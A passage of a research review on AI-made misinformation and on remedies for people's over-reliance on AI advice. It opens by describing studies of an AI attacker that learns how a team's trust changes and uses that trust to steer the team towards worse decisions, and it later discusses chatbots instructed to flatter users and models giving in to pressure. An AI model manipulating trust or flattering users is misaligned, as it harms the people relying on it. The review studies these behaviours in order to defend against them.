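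Research on this kind of attack is at an early stage. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that security researchers have concentrated on AI systems that act alone and neglected how people's changing trust can be exploited. In *Learning to Lie*, the attacker is an AI system that joins three people in a trivia game, learns how their trust in it changes, and uses this to steer the team towards worse decisions. Such a system presumably has to protect its reputation on some questions so that the team will follow it on others.

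### More doubt about images, less about text

How well these tactics work depends on what people already doubt. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* describes a meta-analysis of experiments on misinformation made with generative AI. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, conducted the analysis, which covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies found AI-generated text more accurate and credible than people in earlier studies did, but they were more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes.

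Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is now the more immediate danger. They write that people often find false AI text more believable than true information. They also think the estimates may be too low, because most of the experiments used fixed passages rather than chatbots that can respond to the reader.

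The trends come from comparing studies that used different materials and participants, mostly in the United States and Western Europe, so they don't show how the same people changed over time. Some of the growing scepticism could be due to which fakes researchers chose to show. Viewers still fall for fake videos. Valenzuela and Herasimenka describe how, in March 2026, a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

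People who doubt fake images more aren't necessarily judging better, since they may also doubt real images more. Listeners in the recent study of synthetic speech caught about as many fakes as listeners had in 2021 but wrongly rejected more genuine recordings. If the same is happening with video, people today may be more willing to believe a politician who calls a real video a deepfake than Schiff and colleagues' participants were.

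### Warnings that lower belief in everything

The panel found that the most consistent defence was information given in advance, such as short explanations of how AI generates content, reminders that it makes errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. Valenzuela and Herasimenka report that these lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But these figures cover only false material, so they don't measure whether people got better at telling true content from false.

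Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Doubt*, tested how a warning affected 897 Canadian adults' judgments of true and false news in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how people can use AI tools to create political disinformation, such as a fake article and photograph of Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a similar video about making art, and a third watched nothing. Neither video gave tips on spotting fakes. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and a picture, and said whether the event had happened. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

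The disinformation video raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16% (p = 0.019), with no sign that the effect differed between true and false items. If people would otherwise have called half the items fake, they would call about 54% fake after watching the video. Many viewers said the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

| | No video | Art video | Disinformation video |
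|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment (d′) | 0.12 | about 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Response bias (c; positive means inclined to reject) | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

(The paper prints a d′ of 0.52 for the art group, but its confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.38 implies about 0.2. The signs of c are reversed here to match the formula given earlier.)

People could barely tell true items from false ones in any group, and the warning didn't help. The 16% figure makes the shift in bias look more certain than it is, because the differences in c between the groups weren't statistically significant, and the analysis of single items appears to treat one person's eight answers as if they came from eight people. Still, the direction of the shift fits earlier research that Tulin and colleagues cite, in which warnings about misinformation also lowered belief in genuine news.

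If 95% of the items a reader sees are true, a warning that makes them equally more likely to reject any item will lead them to reject 19 more true items for every extra false one they catch. More specific teaching can avoid this. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that some short lessons improved people's ability to identify fake images by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real ones.

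A general warning can also help someone with something to hide. Schiff and colleagues modelled their claim that truth is hard to know partly on Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, who answered a critical Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days". A teacher could open a lesson on AI with the same sentence, but it gives no evidence about whether the report was accurate.

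## What helps people judge AI output better

To help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones, a remedy has to give them information that differs between the two, or get them to find it themselves, which a general warning does not do. *Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance along similar lines. Some encourage users to weigh the evidence themselves, while others show how reliable the system is, for instance with a confidence score.

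### Confidence scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose an answer, saw a simulated AI system's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles. The researchers called confidence calibrated if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the reverse.

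Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles where its stated confidence was calibrated (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points where it was miscalibrated (0 to 4). People whose first answer was wrong usually corrected it if they received right advice with high confidence, but usually kept it if the right advice came with low confidence.

These figures show how closely people follow a confidence label, but they overstate what real scores could achieve. An ordinarily calibrated system is still wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, whereas a "calibrated" label here was always high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong. Everyone also saw the same system give calibrated labels on eight puzzles and miscalibrated ones on seven, so people followed the labels even though they were little better than chance overall. Nobody saw advice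 without a label, so the experiment can't show whether having labels is better than having none.

People rarely notice when scores are misleading. In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, only 26% of those who saw inflated scores recognised that they were too high. In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people in advance whether the scores were too high, too low or accurate, and gave them the right answers during ten practice tasks. Of those with inflated scores, 74% recognised the problem, but the advice improved their accuracy by about as much as it did for the uninformed group (8.0 points, compared with 7.2).

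These participants followed wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. Their average trust in the system's predictions also fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the system was right 70% of the time in both experiments. They seem to have become less trusting of the whole system instead of just adjusting how they interpreted its scores. Li and Steyvers's participants did learn to correct for inflated scores, but only after seeing the right answer to each of 50 questions. Few users get that much feedback, so making the scores accurate is more promising than teaching people to interpret bad ones.

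Even accurate confidence scores may lead people to put in less effort themselves. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts did this when an AI prediction was confident. They also gave the predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

### Doubt expressed in words

Chatbots usually express confidence in words, if at all. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

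| Opening words | People who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

People relied on "I would answer it's" at least as much as on "pretty sure", even though the first phrase doesn't express certainty. The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of the middle two phrases could be due to chance.

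The experiment on medical questions in which access to AI lowered accuracy also tested expressions of doubt. The AI system answered eight yes-or-no questions, half of them correctly. For one group, the system began half of its answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but". This group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI system never expressed doubt and 74.2% for people without AI. An impersonal version ("It's unclear, but") had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

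The experimenters chose at random which answers would express doubt. On those answers, acceptance fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and from 56.4% to 48.0% when it was wrong. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) stayed at about 1.3, so doubt about a particular answer only made them more cautious about it. But people who saw some doubt were more discerning overall than those who saw none, whose d′ was about 0.8. The doubt may have prompted some of them to look things up. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more than doubt placed at random.

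### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI system answered each question, sometimes with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

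| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Without any help, people's discernment (d′) was negative because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and hardly changed people's overall willingness to accept answers (c), but people were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

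Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, those who opened at least one source for a question got it right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but an attacker could cite fake or inaccurate ones. Showing sources without an explanation also raised people's average confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. This reassurance may be why citations worked so well in the adversarial explanations that Fan and colleagues tested. A source helps people judge an answer only if they read it and it contains the relevant fact.

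Contradictions also helped people catch errors. In one explanation, more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, but the figures given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three explanations were self-contradictory, though, so the difference may partly reflect other features of those three questions.

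Offering a choice of answers has a similar limitation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing people a model's two best answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but produced no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, but over-reliance would have made people less accurate than they were without help.

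### Warnings about flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this can harm relationships and well-being. The table shows differences from the group with no label, as Cohen's d.

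| Outcome | AI only | Flattery warning | Flattery and harm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

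The two flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less but didn't reliably change how they judged their own behaviour. These results differ less than the paper's title suggests, because the estimated drop in people's belief that they were right is nearly as large as the drop in their trust in the chatbot's performance. The confidence intervals for the change in that belief extend to about −0.20, past the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so they can't rule out a useful benefit. The evidence that the harshest warning didn't make people more willing to make amends is firmer, since any increase was probably below 0.09.

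Lower trust plausibly might not weaken a chatbot's influence. A person can decide that a chatbot is biased and still remember the excuses it gave them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that the labels didn't measurably reduce. People may also assume the warning applies to others, or think knowing about flattery protects them from it. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

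The banner also warns users that the chatbot might agree with them when they are wrong, but it can't tell them whether they are wrong this time. Someone who already thinks they behaved well can still take the chatbot's agreement as correct. To check, they would need another opinion, preferably from someone who has heard the other side.

### Thinking before looking

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which included delaying the AI's advice, letting people choose whether to see it, and making them give their own answer first. These measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people tended to like and trust the system less when they performed better with it, and the measures mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

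Asking people to answer before they see an AI's prediction doesn't always help them judge it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, based on records of their grades, debts and family background. An AI system gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Some participants saw the prediction immediately, while others had to commit to an answer first. On this task, answering first increased over-reliance. Explanations raised trust only among people who had answered first.

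The two experiments used different tasks and comparisons, so they don't directly contradict each other. Buçinca and colleagues compared several kinds of forcing with explanations, while Spillner and colleagues tested one kind on its own. Their participants also received no feedback and had only four chances to reject a wrong prediction.

Whether answering first helps may depend on how well people know the limits of their own knowledge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they had been most confident. Relying on confidence this way makes sense if confident people are usually right, but otherwise answering first may just lead them to defend a wrong answer. The study had only 27 participants.

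Asking people to correct an AI system can also distort their view of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), participants reviewed the objects that a system had detected in images. Those who corrected the outlines around the objects trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate than those who only marked its detections right or wrong. Making corrections had no such effect in a more subjective task, choosing which words showed a text's topic.

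Paying people gives them a reason to think harder, but it may not be enough. Payment and feedback together improved discernment in Shaw and Nave's experiment. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment, in which the model was usually wrong. Payment raised accuracy in that experiment from 9% to 16%, while people without AI reached 27%.

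### Lessons and instructions to be sceptical

Two experiments tested whether a few minutes of reading can make people more careful. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students read about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the other 17 read only a short introduction.

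Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, asked 131 people to classify images, first alone and later with AI advice that became much worse for part of the session. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice, and gave the rest neutral instructions. The table uses the same formulas for both experiments.

| Group | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | d′ | c |
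|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 | −0.15 |
| Students, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 | −0.51 |
| Image task, sceptical instruction | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| Image task, neutral instruction | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |

The lesson made students more suspicious and, if anything, less discerning. Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant, and with so few students the fall in discernment (d′) could be due to chance. Students who read the full lesson felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which they most needed to understand.

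The sceptical instruction had almost no effect. In their own analysis, Peters and Scharlau compared each person's performance with and without advice and found that the instruction slightly reduced the benefit of right advice without clearly reducing the harm from wrong advice. Participants saw the instruction only before they started, and the researchers mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance.

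Longer or more practical teaching may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI-literacy training helped pupils better manage their use of a language model in a science task. A short lesson may also work, since Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Teaching people to find a mistake, for example by checking an answer against the numbers in its own explanation, is probably more useful than telling them that AI makes mistakes.

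### Rules for the models themselves

Changing how a chatbot behaves helps even users who never open a source or read a warning. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to admit when it doesn't know something and to express no more or less confidence than it has. It also tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

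OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, also asks for honest expressions of uncertainty and forbids sycophancy. A 2025 revision added a section meant to discourage emotional reliance and isolation. The first version, from 2024, ranked possible responses to a question, with a confident right answer first, a hedged right answer second and a confident wrong answer last. A model can follow that ranking only if it can distinguish its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. The probabilities Steyvers and colleagues measured suggest that models have some of this information, even when their wording doesn't convey it.

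People can't tell from a company's written rules whether its models behave as the company wants. In Naveed and Fain's test, an ordinary OpenAI model gave in to pressure much less often when instructed to put accuracy first, so it was capable of better behaviour. But users trusted the accuracy-first version less, which gives companies a commercial reason not to prioritise accuracy that strongly.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could offer several perspectives on a quarrel, or ask questions before taking a side. Either might reduce the influence of flattery without putting people off, but their experiment tested only labels.

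### Checking who is speaking

None of these remedies does much against a cloned voice or a faked video, where the main question is who or what produced it. A provenance record helps answer that question for files. When someone takes a photograph or generates an image, the camera or software can attach a digitally signed note of how it was made. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so the viewer's software can detect any change to the picture or the note. The best-known standard is C2PA, which companies often present to users as "Content Credentials".

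A signed record of a file's origin could weaken the liar's dividend, because a journalist with a signed original has better evidence against a politician who calls it fake. But a valid signature shows only which device or program signed the file. The file could still show a staged event or a photographed screen. The signature's value also depends on whether the signer is trustworthy and has kept the signing key secret.

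Records are also easy to lose. Taking a screenshot removes them, and some websites strip them from uploaded files. As long as most genuine pictures have no record, a missing record is weak evidence of whether a picture is real. If signed pictures became normal, people might doubt genuine footage from a bystander whose old phone can't sign it.

An ordinary phone call carries no such record of whose voice it is. The best check is to hang up and call the person back on a number saved earlier, or to call a bank on the number printed on the card. This works however good the clone is, because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. It also helps people recognize real calls instead of just making them more suspicious, since a grandson who really is in trouble can confirm it.

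In the earlier scam call example, 10% of the people who believed both the caller and the request didn't check, so 4% of all targets acted. If half of the people who didn't check had called back and discovered the fraud, 2% of targets would have acted.

The number used to check a suspicious call has to come from somewhere other than the call itself. Caller ID isn't enough, because criminals can fake the number it shows. They also prepare for the check by claiming the relative's phone is broken or the matter must stay secret. And the real relative may not answer.

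Calling back also works only for people and organisations the target already knows. Someone courted online for weeks has no earlier number to try, and calling the one in the chat reaches the scammer. An editor who receives an article from an invented journalist has the same problem, and would have to contact a previous employer or someone quoted in the piece, using contact details found independently.
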